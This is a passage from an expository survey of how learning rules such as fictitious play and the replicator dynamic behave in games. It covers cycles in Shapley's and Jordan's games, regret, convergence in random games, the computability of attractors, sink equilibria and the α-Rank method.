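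That defence is persuasive if disturbances can make free tails far rarer than paid tails, for example when rounding sets a small probability to zero. For learners who start with sensible probabilities on all their actions and face no such disturbances, the smaller set is a much better forecast, because the attractor also includes behaviour that soon disappears. Biggar and Papadimitriou suggest that weaker notions of convergence could give sharper predictions in such games.

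## Stable cycles, time averages and regret

Some attractors are too large to be much use for predicting where learners will go. Others are loops made of a few edges of the strategy space, so a forecaster can list, in order, the profiles that play will visit. The oldest example comes from a 1964 paper on fictitious play.

### Shapley's game

In *fictitious play*, each player chooses a best reply to the average of the others' past play. That reply is the action that would have earned the most so far, so fictitious play is follow-the-regularized-leader without the penalty. Researchers once conjectured that average play would converge to equilibrium in every game, and they proved this for two-player zero-sum games and two-by-two games. Shapley (1964), in *Some Topics in Two-Person Games*, showed that average play can fail to converge when each player has three actions.

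| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Row 2** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Row 3** | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

The row player earns a point by choosing the same number as the column player. The column player earns a point at three other profiles. In the only Nash equilibrium, both players choose each action with probability 1/3. But best replies lead round a loop of six profiles:

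(1, 1) → (1, 3) → (3, 3) → (3, 2) → (2, 2) → (2, 1) → (1, 1).

Play stays at each profile for a run of rounds, until one player's total for another action catches up with the total for the action in use. The run at (1, 3), for example, ends when the row player's total for action 3 reaches its total for action 1. To see how long that takes, follow the row player's totals from the moment it last gave up action 3:

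- At the end of the run at (3, 2), the totals for actions 3 and 2 are level.
- During the run at (2, 2), action 2 pulls ahead of action 3 by the length of that run.
- During the run at (2, 1), action 1 catches up with action 2, and action 3 stays where it was.
- During the run at (1, 1), action 1 gains a further lead equal to the length of that run.

So the run at (1, 3) must be as long as the runs at (1, 1) and (2, 2) put together. By the same reasoning, each run is as long as the one before it plus the one three before it. Apart from rounding, runs of 4, 6 and 9 rounds are followed by runs of 13, 19 and 28. The ratio between successive runs approaches the number θ that satisfies θ³ = θ² + 1, which is about 1.466. A lap has six runs, so each lap takes θ⁶, or about 9.9, times as long as the last.

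Because of this growth, the latest lap always makes up about 90% of all play so far, and average play never settles. Each time the row player switches away from an action, it has spent about 59% of its time on that action, 28% on the one before and 13% on the third. Two runs later, the same shares belong to different actions. The averages keep moving around a hexagon that does not contain the equilibrium. Shapley proved that averages fail to converge for all payoffs that satisfy certain inequalities, so the result does not depend on the exact numbers in the table.

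Replicator learners behave in much the same way. They play the softmax of their running totals, so a lead of 10 gives odds of about 22,000 to 1 in favour of the leading action. As the leads grow, play stays very close to one corner for a long time, moves quickly to the next, and stays there for longer.

### Jordan's game

Three players with two actions each can produce a similar loop. In one form of a game that J. S. Jordan published in 1993, each player shows a coin and earns a point if it differs from the previous player's coin, where player 3 comes before player 1. Three players can't all differ from their predecessors, so somebody always wants to switch. From (heads, heads, tails), player 2 switches, then player 3, then player 1, and so on. Play visits all six profiles in which the coins are not all the same and returns to the start after six switches.

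Two numbers are enough to follow fictitious play here. Just after a switch, let g be the lead that the next player to switch still has for its current action, and h the corresponding lead for the player after that. The player who has just switched has no lead at all. The next run lasts for a time g, because that is how long the first lead takes to disappear. Meanwhile the other two players' leads each grow by g. After the switch, the two numbers have therefore become

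new g = g + h, new h = g.

Each run is thus as long as the previous two combined, as in the Fibonacci sequence, and the ratio of each run to the one before approaches the golden ratio, about 1.618. Over six switches, g becomes 13g + 8h and h becomes 8g + 5h. Each lap eventually takes about 17.9 times as long as the one before.

### A test for stable cycles

*Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (Biggar and Papadimitriou, 2026) turns this kind of calculation into a test that works for any game. It studies the best-response dynamic, which traces the same paths as continuous-time fictitious play at a different speed. Under this dynamic, play moves from one profile to another only along arrows of the preference graph, so any repeating sequence of profiles is a closed walk in that graph.

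Write w for the list of all running totals, one for each action of each player. Suppose play is at profile p and the next change is for one player to switch from action s to action s′. Let u(p) be the list of rates at which all the totals grow while play stays at p. The wait before the switch is the lead of s over s′ divided by the rate at which s′ catches up:

τ = (w(s) − w(s′)) / (u(p)(s′) − u(p)(s)).

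At the switch, the totals are w + τ·u(p). Since τ is a linear function of w, a matrix maps the old totals to the new ones. Each arrow has one such matrix, and multiplying them in order around the cycle gives the matrix that maps the totals at the start of a lap to those at the end.

A cycle is *stable* in their sense if, from every point in some open set of starting totals, play follows the cycle forever and the totals settle into the same proportions. The test requires the matrix for the whole lap to have a real eigenvalue greater than 1 that is larger in size than all the others. Following the cycle from that eigenvalue's eigenvector must also give the right leading actions at every step and only positive waits. A cycle that meets these conditions is stable. A stable cycle must also meet them, except that its waits may be zero, so the test is inconclusive if zero waits are the only failure.

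In Jordan's game, the lap that takes (g, h) to (13g + 8h, 8g + 5h) has eigenvalues of about 17.94 and 0.056. The eigenvector for 17.94 has g equal to 1.618 times h. Since g and h are both positive there, the players switch in the right order and every wait is positive. The other eigenvalue is small, so any other starting ratio between the leads soon approaches 1.618. The two eigenvalues multiply to 1 because learning preserves volume in the space of running totals.

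Biggar and Papadimitriou also proved that a cycle is stable under the best-response dynamic exactly when it is stable under the replicator dynamic. The two dynamics differ only in how players turn their totals into actions. Far from a switch, a replicator learner with large leads plays almost exactly like a best-responder. Near a switch it mixes for a while, but the resulting error over a full lap tends to zero as the totals grow, which they do on a stable cycle because the eigenvalue is greater than 1.

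Checking whether a given cycle is stable takes time polynomial in the cycle's length and the size of the game, but the cycle may be very long because it can visit the same profile several times. Finding a stable cycle, or showing that a game has none, may be much harder.

Another theorem, which doesn't use payoff values, shows that a cycle is an attractor of the replicator dynamic if it is a sink equilibrium, meaning that the only outgoing arrow at each profile leads to the next profile on the cycle. If the cycle has more than four profiles, the attractor consists of just the edges between them. In Jordan's game, the attractor is six edges of a cube, while the Nash equilibrium lies in the cube's interior. In Shapley's game, ties in the payoff table let play leave the loop. At (1, 1), for example, the column player is indifferent between columns 1 and 2. Slightly lowering both players' payoffs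 at the three unused profiles removes these ties and makes the loop a sink equilibrium.

The earlier test based on pseudoconvex cavities covered only cycles in which every arrow has the same gain. Abbadi and colleagues note that their resilience test also proves that Jordan's loop is an attractor, and that neither theorem implies the other. Whether the new theorem extends beyond the replicator dynamic is an open question.

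Most stable cycles are neither sink equilibria nor attractors. Learners converge to them from an open set of starting points where every action has positive probability, but the convergence isn't uniform. A forecaster who looks only for attractors would therefore miss some cycles that learners follow.

### Why four-cycles are different

A cycle with only four profiles involves two players with two actions each, as in matching pennies. Call the profiles (s₁, r₁), (s₁, r₂), (s₂, r₂) and (s₂, r₁), and let α₁, α₂, α₃ and α₄ be the gains from the switches that lead from each to the next. Start when player 1 has just switched to s₁ and player 2's total for r₁ leads its total for r₂ by x. The four runs then go as follows:

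1. Against s₁, r₂ catches up at rate α₁, so the run lasts T₁ = x/α₁. Meanwhile s₁ builds a lead of α₄T₁ over s₂.
2. Player 1 needs T₂ = α₄T₁/α₂ to lose that lead, and r₂ builds a lead of α₁T₂.
3. Player 2 needs T₃ = α₁T₂/α₃ to lose its lead, and s₂ builds a lead of α₂T₃.
4. Player 1 needs T₄ = α₂T₃/α₄ to lose its lead, and r₁ builds a lead of α₃T₄.

Substituting backwards gives α₃T₄ = α₁T₁ = x, so player 2's lead returns to its starting value. The matrix for the lap is the identity on these two-by-two totals. Every lap takes the same time, and a small disturbance moves play to a neighbouring orbit, where it stays. Such a cycle can therefore persist without being stable in the sense above.

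The time averages reach the equilibrium. Player 1 uses s₁ during the first two runs, which make up a fraction α₃/(α₁ + α₃) of each lap. This fraction is the probability of s₁ that makes player 2 indifferent between r₁ and r₂. If the two-by-two cycle is part of a larger game, Biggar and Papadimitriou show that learners can keep following it if and only if its mixed rest point is a Nash equilibrium of the larger game, apart from borderline cases with ties. An unused action earns the same average over a lap as it would at that rest point, so if it does better than the actions in use, the player who has it eventually switches to it.

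When a four-cycle is also a sink equilibrium, as in matching pennies with passing, its attractor is the whole two-by-two face, not just the four edges.

With equal gains, each run in a four-cycle is as long as the one before it. In Jordan's and Shapley's games, leads left over from earlier runs lengthen each run, and the averages do not converge. This may explain why learning looks reassuring in small games. Biggar and Papadimitriou cite a proof that when one of two players has only two actions, fictitious play almost always ends at a pure equilibrium or a four-cycle, so its averages converge. They also cite Vijay Krishna and Tomas Sjöström's result that in a two-player game with an equilibrium that uses every action, averages do not converge on any cycle longer than a four-cycle.

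Human players may not behave this way. *A Simple Test of Learning Theory* reports an experiment in which fixed pairs repeatedly played one of two three-by-three games, each with a single mixed equilibrium. Theory predicted that the equilibrium of one game would be unstable if payoffs were high enough. Play cycled strongly, but its average was close to equilibrium in every treatment, possibly because people give little weight to rounds far in the past, so their cycles need not keep lengthening.

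### Regret and coarse correlated equilibria

There is another way to forecast learning that doesn't require knowing the learning rule. A player's *regret* up to time T is the gap between what its best single action would have earned against the others' actual play and what the player did earn:

Regret(T) = max over actions a of ∫₀ᵀ [uᵢ(a, x₋ᵢ(t)) − uᵢ(x(t))] dt.

A learner has *no regret* if this gap, divided by T, tends to zero or below. Abbadi and colleagues recall that under continuous-time FTRL, total regret never exceeds the difference between the largest and smallest values of the penalty h. For a replicator learner that starts with an even mix over three actions, this bound is log 3, or about 1.1, so after 110 time units no fixed action could have improved its average payoff by more than 0.01.

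Now suppose that every player has no regret. Let π(a) be the share of time that the players spend on each pure profile a, averaged over the whole history. In the long run, π comes arbitrarily close to satisfying

Σ_a π(a)·uᵢ(a) ≥ Σ_a π(a)·uᵢ(b, a₋ᵢ) for every player i and every action b.

A distribution π over pure profiles that satisfies these inequalities is a *coarse correlated equilibrium*. If a mediator offers to draw a profile from π and play it for everyone, no player gains by refusing and committing to a fixed action before the draw, provided the others accept. Every Nash equilibrium is a coarse correlated equilibrium, but here the players' actions may be correlated because the players respond to a shared history.

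This forecast guarantees that each player does about as well, on average, as its best fixed action would have done, and so at least as well as it could ensure if the others were trying to hurt it. In two-player zero-sum games, both players can meet this standard only if the average payoff equals the value of the game and each player's average mix is an equilibrium strategy. This is why the averages matched the equilibrium in matching pennies. *Beyond the Nash Equilibrium Barrier* (Kleinberg, Ligett and colleagues, 2011) also cites results that in broad classes of games, the standard bounds on the inefficiency of equilibria apply equally to any no-regret learners.

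Shapley's game shows that the forecast may determine little else about play. In continuous-time fictitious play, each player uses the action with the highest running total, so that total grows at exactly the rate at which the player earns, and regret never grows. Yet play cycles, and its average π keeps moving around within the set of coarse correlated equilibria without approaching any one of them. That set contains both the Nash equilibrium, where each player earns 1/3, and an even mix of the six profiles on the loop, where each earns 1/2.

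The set of coarse correlated equilibria can also include behaviour that no sensible learner would keep up. Suppose two players each get a payoff of 1 if they both choose A or both choose B, and 0 otherwise. Give each player a second version of each action, A′ and B′, which works identically but lowers that player's payoff by 0.1. If they play (A′, A′) half the time and (B′, B′) the other half, each gets 0.9 on average, whereas switching to any fixed action would give at most 0.5. This is therefore a coarse correlated equilibrium, even though both players always use the worse version of an action. Under the replicator dynamic, A′ would steadily lose ground to A and disappear. *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness* (Bichler, Mertikopoulos and colleagues, 2025) cites a general result of this kind, and calls coarse correlated equilibrium a fairly weak solution concept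 for that reason.

Low regret does not rule out chaos either. Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras (2021), in *Learning in Matrix Games can be Arbitrarily Complex*, proved that replicator learning in two-player games can approximate essentially any smooth dynamical system arbitrarily closely. As an example, they built a game whose play follows the Lorenz attractor, a set on which tiny differences in starting position soon lead to completely different paths. The players' regret still vanishes. The construction gives both players the same payoffs and the same starting mix, so their strategies stay identical, and it does not show that such games are common. But it does mean that any general method for predicting the details of replicator play would also have to work for smooth dynamical systems in general.

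Chain components and attractors are therefore useful for predicting which combinations of actions will occur together and which may follow others, since this requires a forecast of the dynamics. In Jordan's game, for example, the attractor rules out all three players showing the same coin for any substantial share of the time once play has approached the loop. Regret is the better starting point for estimating what players will earn over a long period when we know only that they learn competently.

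### When cycling pays better than equilibrium

Learners can do well even when they fail to converge, as Kleinberg and colleagues showed by changing one payoff in Jordan's game. A player still earns 1 for showing heads when the previous player shows tails, but now earns M for showing tails when the previous player shows heads. Matching the previous player earns nothing.

When M = 9, every player in the only Nash equilibrium shows heads with probability 0.1 and earns 0.9, for a total of 2.7. At each of the six profiles on the loop, one player earns 9, another earns 1 and the third earns nothing, for a total of 10, which is the most the three can earn together. In general, the equilibrium total is 3M/(M + 1), which is always below 3, while the total on the loop is M + 1, which grows without limit as M increases.

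For M of at least 7, Kleinberg and colleagues proved that the replicator dynamic approaches the loop from every starting point with all actions in use, unless all three players start with the same probability of heads. In that case, their probabilities stay equal and they converge to the equilibrium. The proof is long because the total payoff doesn't always rise as play approaches the loop. The 2026 theorem on cyclic sink equilibria gives a shorter proof that the loop attracts nearby play for any M, but it doesn't establish how far the loop's basin extends.

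The gain leaves no player worse off in the long run. If the previous player shows heads a fraction q of the time, always showing tails would earn 9q and always showing heads would earn 1 − q. At least one of these is 0.9 or more. Replicator learners have no regret, so each player's long-run average is at least 0.9, which is what it would earn at equilibrium. But the laps get longer, so a player may wait a very long time to earn 9 again.

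Ligett and Piliouras (2011) point out that low regret alone could not have guaranteed this result. Players at a Nash equilibrium have no regret, so a payoff guarantee that covers all no-regret learners can't be higher than the payoff at the worst equilibrium. The high payoffs come from the dynamics of these particular learners.

A single game constructed as an example does not show that cycling usually benefits the players. Kleinberg and colleagues cite earlier work in which sink equilibria were far worse than Nash equilibria, and in matching pennies cycling gives the same average payoffs as the Nash equilibrium. A high total payoff for the players also does not measure the effect on other people. For example, sellers whose prices cycle may all earn more than at equilibrium because their customers pay more.

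### How often learning converges

Several groups have studied games with random payoffs to measure how often play fails to converge. In Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer (2017), *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games*, two players take turns choosing best replies until they reach a pure equilibrium or enter a cycle. With 30 actions each and unrelated payoffs, 84% of games have at least one such cycle, and 36% have no pure equilibrium. About 48% have both, so whether play converges depends on where it starts. Competition makes cycles more common. With 10 actions each and a correlation of −0.7 between the two players' payoffs, only 2.7% of games have no cycle.

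To test whether these cycles matter for more realistic learners, Pangallo and colleagues simulated six learning rules, including fictitious play and the replicator dynamic, in 1,000 random games with 20 actions per player and 100 starting points each. They used the share of actions on best-reply cycles, compared with those at pure equilibria, to predict how often each rule would fail to converge. The weighted R² was above 0.75 for every rule. The prediction works for groups of similar games but is unreliable for any single game. The learners usually didn't follow the best-reply cycle itself, and some became chaotic. Under the rules that never discount past play, including the replicator dynamic, one action after another dominated for exponentially longer periods, as in Shapley's game.

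Karelas, Lugosi and Zhang (2026), in *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games*, studied how the number and length of these loops change as the number of actions n grows. If the players' payoffs are independent, a game has about ½ log n loops on average, counting pure equilibria as the shortest kind, and the longest loop's length is on the order of √n. With 10,000 actions each, one would therefore expect only four or five loops, the longest containing roughly a hundred profiles. If both players always receive the same payoff, every loop is a pure equilibrium, and there are about n/2 of them. By contrast, only about one in 9,000 random zero-sum games with ten actions each has a pure equilibrium, according to a formula the paper quotes.

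With more than two players, the order of moves can affect whether they reach an equilibrium. In *Best-response dynamics, playing sequences, and convergence to equilibrium in random games*, Heinrich, Jang and colleagues (2021) found that players who choose best replies in a fixed rotation reach a pure equilibrium in a vanishingly small fraction of large games. If the order is random, they reach one in almost all large games that have one, because the randomness keeps breaking up cycles until play happens to reach an equilibrium.

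Learners who all adjust their probabilities at the same time may never settle down. *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games* (Galla and Farmer, 2011) simulated two players in random games and found fixed points, cycles and chaos with so many dimensions that play was effectively random. *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (Sanders, Galla and Farmer, 2016) extended this to more players, using a rule like multiplicative weights that gradually discounts old payoffs. Play settles at a single fixed point if the players discount old payoffs quickly enough or respond weakly enough to payoffs, but the range of settings that achieve this shrinks towards nothing as the number of players grows. Outside that range, players with opposed interests tend to become chaotic, while players with shared interests tend to have many fixed points they might reach. In one chaotic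 three-player example, the probability of an action varied over time by a factor of up to 10²⁰.

The calculation behind this result assumes a very large number of actions. Simulations can check only small cases, because a game with ten players and ten actions each already has 100 billion payoffs. The result still suggests that the two-player games used in most of the theory are unusually well behaved.

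Bichler and colleagues offer a way to place a particular game on this spectrum. Label each arrow of the preference graph with the gain from that switch. In a *harmonic* game, the gains on the arrows into each profile add up to the same total as the gains on the arrows out of it, as they do in matching pennies. The gains in any game split in exactly one way into a part that belongs to a potential game and a part that belongs to a harmonic one. The game's *potentialness* is

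(size of potential part) / (size of potential part + size of harmonic part).

Potentialness is 1 for potential games and 0 for harmonic ones. Shapley's game scores 0.36, and versions of Jordan's game with random payoffs score between 0 and 0.5. The paper's experiments draw a million random games for each combination of player count and action count. Learners rarely converge when potentialness is below 0.4 and mostly converge when it is above 0.6. Larger games tend to have lower scores.

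These convergence rates cover only games with a strict equilibrium, the only kind of point to which FTRL learners can reliably converge. About 37% of large random games have no such equilibrium, so learners converge less often across all games.

Random games are also a questionable guide to real ones, because people design markets and other institutions, whose payoffs have structure. Bichler and colleagues computed the potentialness of several standard auctions and contests in which bidders know one another's valuations. It was fairly high for first-price auctions, second-price auctions and contests in which a higher bid raises the chance of winning, and the learners converged in all three. All-pay auctions, in which losers also pay their bids, had much lower potentialness and have no pure equilibrium, and the learners did not converge.

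## What can be computed, and at what cost

Each test described so far applies only to certain sets, such as cycles or sink equilibria that pass the pseudoconvexity or resilience test. A more general method approximates the chain components of any continuous learning rule in any finite game. It divides the strategy space into a finite number of cells, but it needs so many cells that it is practical only for very small games.

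### Cells and arrows

The method has five steps:

1. Cut the strategy space into small cells, usually cubes.
2. For each cell, find a region that is certain to contain every profile the players could reach from that cell in one step (or, in continuous time, after some fixed time).
3. Draw an arrow from the cell to every cell that this region touches.
4. Find the strongly connected components, which are the largest groups of cells that can all reach one another along arrows. Keep only the *recurrent* groups, where some path of arrows leads from a cell back to itself.
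5. Draw each recurrent group as one node, with an arrow from one node to another wherever a path of cells connects them. This is the Morse graph.

Step 4 is fast. *Rigorously Characterizing Dynamics with Machine Learning* (2025) lists algorithms, such as Tarjan's, whose running time is proportional to the size of the graph.

In the earlier example, a player's first action always earns one point more than the second, so dx/dt = x(1 − x). We can divide the interval from 0 to 1 into ten equal cells and follow play for one unit of time. A player who starts in the first cell, between 0 and 0.1, ends between 0 and 0.232, so arrows lead from this cell to the first three cells. A player who starts between 0.1 and 0.2 ends between 0.232 and 0.405, outside the starting cell. Only the first and last cells have arrows to themselves, and no arrow leads to a lower cell. The Morse graph therefore has two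 nodes, with the first cell above the last. The true chain components are the points 0 and 1, so these cells locate them to within 0.1.

In most games, nobody can calculate the exact range of places that play can reach from a cell. *Morse Graphs* (2022), which applies the method to robot controllers, instead uses a Lipschitz constant, an upper limit on how much the rule can stretch distances. The method computes where the cell's centre goes and adds a margin on each side. In the example, the constant is 2.72, so the margin is 2.72 times half a cell's width, or 0.136. With this margin, the ten cells form five recurrent groups instead of two. Three of the five, the cells that start at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.7, contain no recurrent points.

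*Characterizing High-dimensional Dynamics by Combinatorial-Topological Methods on a Latent Space* (2026) notes that this can happen in general, so a node in the Morse graph does not prove that play can stay in the corresponding region. Smaller cells help. With cells 0.01 wide and the same crude margin, every recurrent cell in the example lies within 0.03 of either 0 or 1.

### What a finite grid can prove

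Every chain recurrent point lies in a grid cell that the arrows lead back to. The arrows from each cell cover everywhere play could go from there, plus a small margin, so a chain with small enough jumps always follows the arrows. If such a chain returns to its starting point, the arrows lead back to the starting cell.

Conversely, a closed path of cells gives a chain whose jumps are at most as long as the cells and their margins. As the cells shrink, these jumps shrink too, and only the chain recurrent points remain. *Persistence of Morse Decompositions over Grid Resolution for Maps and Time Series* (Wiseman, 2020) cites several proofs of this for slightly different settings.

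These guarantees make the chain recurrent set computable from one side only. An analyst can prove that a point is not chain recurrent by using a fine enough grid. The cell containing a chain recurrent point is recurrent on every grid, but the analyst can never be sure that a finer grid won't exclude the point. *On the Algorithmic Descriptive Complexity of Attractors in Topological Dynamics* (Rojas and Sablik, 2023) calls a closed set of this kind *upper computable*.

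The earlier circle example shows how much grid size can matter. Every point is chain recurrent under dθ/dt = 1 − cos θ, but only two are with 0.999 in place of the 1. They are 0.09 apart, so a cell 0.1 wide can contain both, and the whole circle then looks recurrent under either equation. A finer grid distinguishes the two equations, but it would also fail if the constant were closer to 1, and no finite grid can confirm that the constant is exactly 1.

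Even a coarse grid can prove that a region is a trapping region. If no arrow leaves a set of cells, the rule maps the region they cover into its own interior.

Wiseman also shows that if one grid subdivides another, every recurrent group on the finer grid lies inside a recurrent group on the coarser one. An analyst can therefore start with large cells and subdivide only the recurrent ones. In the coordination game, this soon leaves only small neighbourhoods of the five fixed points. In matching pennies, every cell is recurrent at every resolution, so this approach saves no computation.

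### The number of cells

A game with two players and two actions each has a two-dimensional strategy space, so dividing each axis into ten intervals gives 100 cells. With ten actions each, every player has nine probabilities to choose freely, so the space has 18 dimensions and the same division gives 10¹⁸ cells.

Most of these cubes lie outside the strategy space, because a player's probabilities cannot add up to more than one. About 2.4 billion remain. But if the region in step 2 is wide enough to touch two cells along each axis, 2¹⁸ arrows leave each cell, or about 600 trillion in total. The grid is still coarse, since an even mix over ten actions gives each action a probability of 0.1, the width of a whole cell. With a hundred cells per axis, the strategy space contains about 10²⁵ cells.

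The payoff table for the same game has only 200 entries, and the preference graph has 100 nodes. *Characterizing High-dimensional Dynamics* tries to reduce the computation by building the grid in a "latent space", a description of the system with fewer dimensions. This can help only when a few numbers capture most of what the learners do.

### A game that can run any program

A more precise question is whether play from a given starting point ever enters a given region. *No-Regret Learning in Games is Turing Complete* (Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras, 2022) proves that no algorithm can answer this for all games, even when there are only two players and they learn by the replicator dynamic. There is a game in which the dynamic can simulate a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that has unlimited memory and can run any program. Each program corresponds to a starting point and each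 possible output to a region of the strategy space, and play enters that region exactly when the program stops with that output. Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will stop, so none can decide for every starting point whether play will enter these regions.

The proof builds the game in four steps:

1. It starts from a system of polynomial equations that Robert Cardona, Eva Miranda and Daniel Peralta-Salas constructed while studying fluids. A point that moves on a 17-dimensional sphere according to these equations can imitate a universal machine.
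2. The sphere sits in an 18-dimensional space. To extend the motion to the whole space, the proof adds the term xᵢ(1 − R) to the equation for each coordinate xᵢ, where R is the squared distance from the centre. Then dR/dt = 2R(1 − R), so any point except the centre moves towards the sphere, where R = 1.
3. The proof shifts the whole picture until every coordinate stays positive.
4. A change of variables turns any such polynomial system into replicator play in a larger game, which needs roughly one action for each distinct term in the equations.

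The equations have 18 variables and degree 58, so the game could need up to 1.25 × 10¹⁷ actions, though Andrade and colleagues expect that a much smaller game would be enough. This particular game is unlikely to come up in practice, and the theorem doesn't make any ordinary game hard to analyse. In matching pennies, for example, it is easy to tell which profiles the players will visit, because the product x(1 − x)y(1 − y) stays constant.

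Andrade and colleagues also conclude that convergence to equilibrium can be undecidable, because it is a special case of entering a region. This conclusion needs further argument, since a special case of an undecidable problem can be easy to decide. The regions in their proof represent the outputs of programs, and the construction does not ensure that they are neighbourhoods of equilibria.

The theorem also applies only to continuous time. Multiplicative weights follows the replicator dynamic closely for a while, but the bound on the error grows exponentially with the number of rounds. Andrade and colleagues therefore showed only that, with a small enough step size, multiplicative weights can simulate programs whose outcome is known after a fixed number of steps. They left open whether it can simulate all programs.

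### Why both results are true

The grid method always gives an answer, even though no general algorithm can decide the question about regions. These results are compatible because the grid method allows small jumps, while the undecidable question is about exact play.

To find out whether play from a point p ever enters an open region U, an analyst can run two procedures side by side. One simulates play more and more precisely and stops if play definitely enters U. The other draws finer and finer grids and stops if no path of arrows leads from p's cell to any cell that touches U. Neither procedure gives a wrong answer, but neither will stop if exact play stays out of U forever while arbitrarily small jumps could bring it in. This must happen for some programs in Andrade and colleagues' game, since otherwise the two procedures together would decide whether any given program stops.

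Matching pennies has the same gap if p is (0.9, 0.5) and U is a small disc around the centre. Exact play from p never enters U, but small jumps can carry it there, so every grid contains a path from p to U. Only the conserved product can show that exact play stays outside U.

Fitzsimmons and Liu (2020), in *A Necessary Condition on Chain Reachable Robustness of Dynamical Systems*, call a system *robust* if small jumps lead to essentially the same points as exact play. They cite a proof that the set of points play can reach is computable exactly when the system is robust. They were looking for a practical test for robustness but found that it is a very strong requirement. If a continuous rule on a connected, compact space is robust from every starting point, all its fixed points and cycles must be stable.

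The replicator dynamic fails this condition in almost every game. Every pure profile is a fixed point, and it is unstable if any player would gain by leaving it. But the condition covers all starting points, including some that may not matter in practice. In the example dx/dt = x(1 − x), play that starts at exactly 0 stays there, although a tiny jump would send it to 1. If play starts at 0.4, small jumps make almost no difference.

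### Whether noise makes prediction easier

A bounded strategy space can hold unlimited memory only in the exact digits of the players' probabilities, and random noise would erase all but the first few digits. In *Noise vs computational intractability in dynamics*, Braverman, Grigo and Rojas (2012) studied rules in which play moves as usual at each step and then jumps to a random point within a distance ε. They proved that, for almost every ε, all the long-run distributions that cannot be split into simpler ones are computable, even when those of the noiseless rule are not.

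If there is only one such distribution and the rule is easy to compute, the time needed to compute the distribution to within an error of α grows as a power of 1/α. With Gaussian noise and a further condition on the rule, each extra digit of accuracy takes much less time. Braverman and colleagues estimate that a noisy system has about as much computing power as a machine whose memory is proportional to log(1/ε). Making the noise a thousand times smaller would add only about ten bits of memory for each probability. However, the running times also include a factor that depends on the system and on ε and could be enormous in a large game. The theorems also address how often play visits a region in the long run, not whether a particular trajectory ever enters it.

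Braverman and colleagues conjecture that in systems with finitely many dimensions, small disturbances always remove this kind of non-computability. *Robust non-computability of dynamical systems and computability of robust dynamical systems* (Graça and Zhong, 2023) appears to give a counterexample. It describes a rule in three-dimensional space with a stable fixed point whose basin no algorithm can compute. The same is true for every sufficiently similar rule.

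However, Graça and Zhong change the rule once and then follow it exactly, whereas Braverman and colleagues add fresh noise at every step. Graça and Zhong's construction also needs unlimited space. It represents each state of a Turing machine by a point with whole-number coordinates, and the rule corrects errors of up to a quarter of the distance between neighbouring points. A strategy space has room for only finitely many points at least one unit apart, so this construction would not work there.

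Graça and Zhong also prove that basins are computable on a bounded region of the plane if the system is *structurally stable*, meaning that no small change to the equations alters the overall pattern of trajectories. Two-by-two games have two-dimensional strategy spaces, but this result doesn't cover all of them. Matching pennies, for example, is not structurally stable, because a slight drift towards playing both actions equally often turns its loops into spirals.

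Attractors can be non-computable. Rojas and Sablik construct a computable rule on an interval in which almost all starting points lead to the same attractor, but no algorithm can compute that attractor to arbitrary accuracy. Their definition of an attractor does not require a trapping region. An analyst who has a trapping region can follow it forwards in time to get smaller and smaller regions that all contain the attractor. As with the grid, the analyst can keep ruling out points but may never know how close the current region is to the attractor.

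### Nash equilibria and sink equilibria

Computing a Nash equilibrium is hard even with two players. The problem is complete for PPAD, a class of problems in which a solution always exists because a path with a known starting point must have another end. That path may be exponentially long. Biggar and colleagues say that nobody can compute Nash equilibria efficiently unless every problem in PPAD has a fast algorithm. According to Biggar and Papadimitriou, this difficulty was one reason Goemans, Mirrokni and Vetta proposed sink equilibria.

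Sink equilibria are much easier to find when the full payoff table is available. The preference graph can have many more arrows than the table has entries, but *Swim till You Sink* (Hakim, Milionis and colleagues, 2024) shows that most of these arrows are unnecessary. With the other players' actions fixed, each player's actions can be sorted by payoff, and the graph needs only an arrow from each action to the next better one, plus a few arrows for ties. This doesn't change which profiles can reach which, and in a ten-by-ten game without ties it reduces the number of arrows from 900 to 180. Sink equilibria can therefore be found in time nearly proportional to the size of the payoff table.

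The payoff table becomes impractically large when there are many players. With 30 players and two actions each, it has about 32 billion entries. If each player's payoff depends only on their own action and those of three neighbours, 480 numbers describe the whole game. For such *graphical games*, Alex Fabrikant and Christos Papadimitriou showed in 2008 that finding sink equilibria is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory but no limit on time.

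Nash equilibrium therefore has the computational advantage for these games. Computing an approximate Nash equilibrium of a graphical game is still in PPAD, which is contained in PSPACE. Sink equilibria have the advantage only when the payoff table is small enough to write down.

Biggar and Papadimitriou's counterexamples showed that sink equilibria are not always attractors, so finding them quickly does not fully solve the original problem. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that polynomial-time algorithms can find the attractors of the replicator dynamic and determine which one play reaches from a given starting point. Turing completeness does not refute this, because an analyst might know which attractor play will end up in without knowing which parts of it play will visit.

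### α-Rank

When a game has several sink equilibria, we also need to predict how likely each one is. Omidshafiei and colleagues first turn each sink equilibrium into a random walk, which they call a *Markov-Conley chain*. At each step, the walk either stays where it is or follows an arrow. All strictly profitable arrows from a profile are equally likely, and arrows between tied profiles are less likely. The walk can't leave its sink equilibrium, so it can't show how likely different sink equilibria are relative to each other.

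Their ranking method, α-Rank, therefore adds rare mistakes. It was designed to compare AI agents, so each "action" in the game is the choice of a whole agent, and the payoffs come from matches between agents. It works as follows:

1. Build the payoff table from the match results.
2. Imagine a population of m individuals for each player, all using the same agent. Occasionally one individual switches to a random agent, and the others may then copy it. If the new agent earns Δ more than the old one, the probability that it takes over the population is (1 − e^(−αΔ)) / (1 − e^(−mαΔ)), or 1/m if Δ = 0. The number α sets how strongly payoffs affect copying.
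3. Calculate the share of time that the populations spend at each profile in the long run.
4. Repeat with larger and larger α until the ranking stops changing, and then rank the agents by these shares.

With m = 50 and α = 1, an agent that earns one point more has a 63% chance of taking over. The chance is 2% for an equally good agent and about 3 × 10⁻²² for one that earns a point less. For large α, play therefore almost always follows the arrows of the preference graph and very rarely leaves a sink equilibrium.

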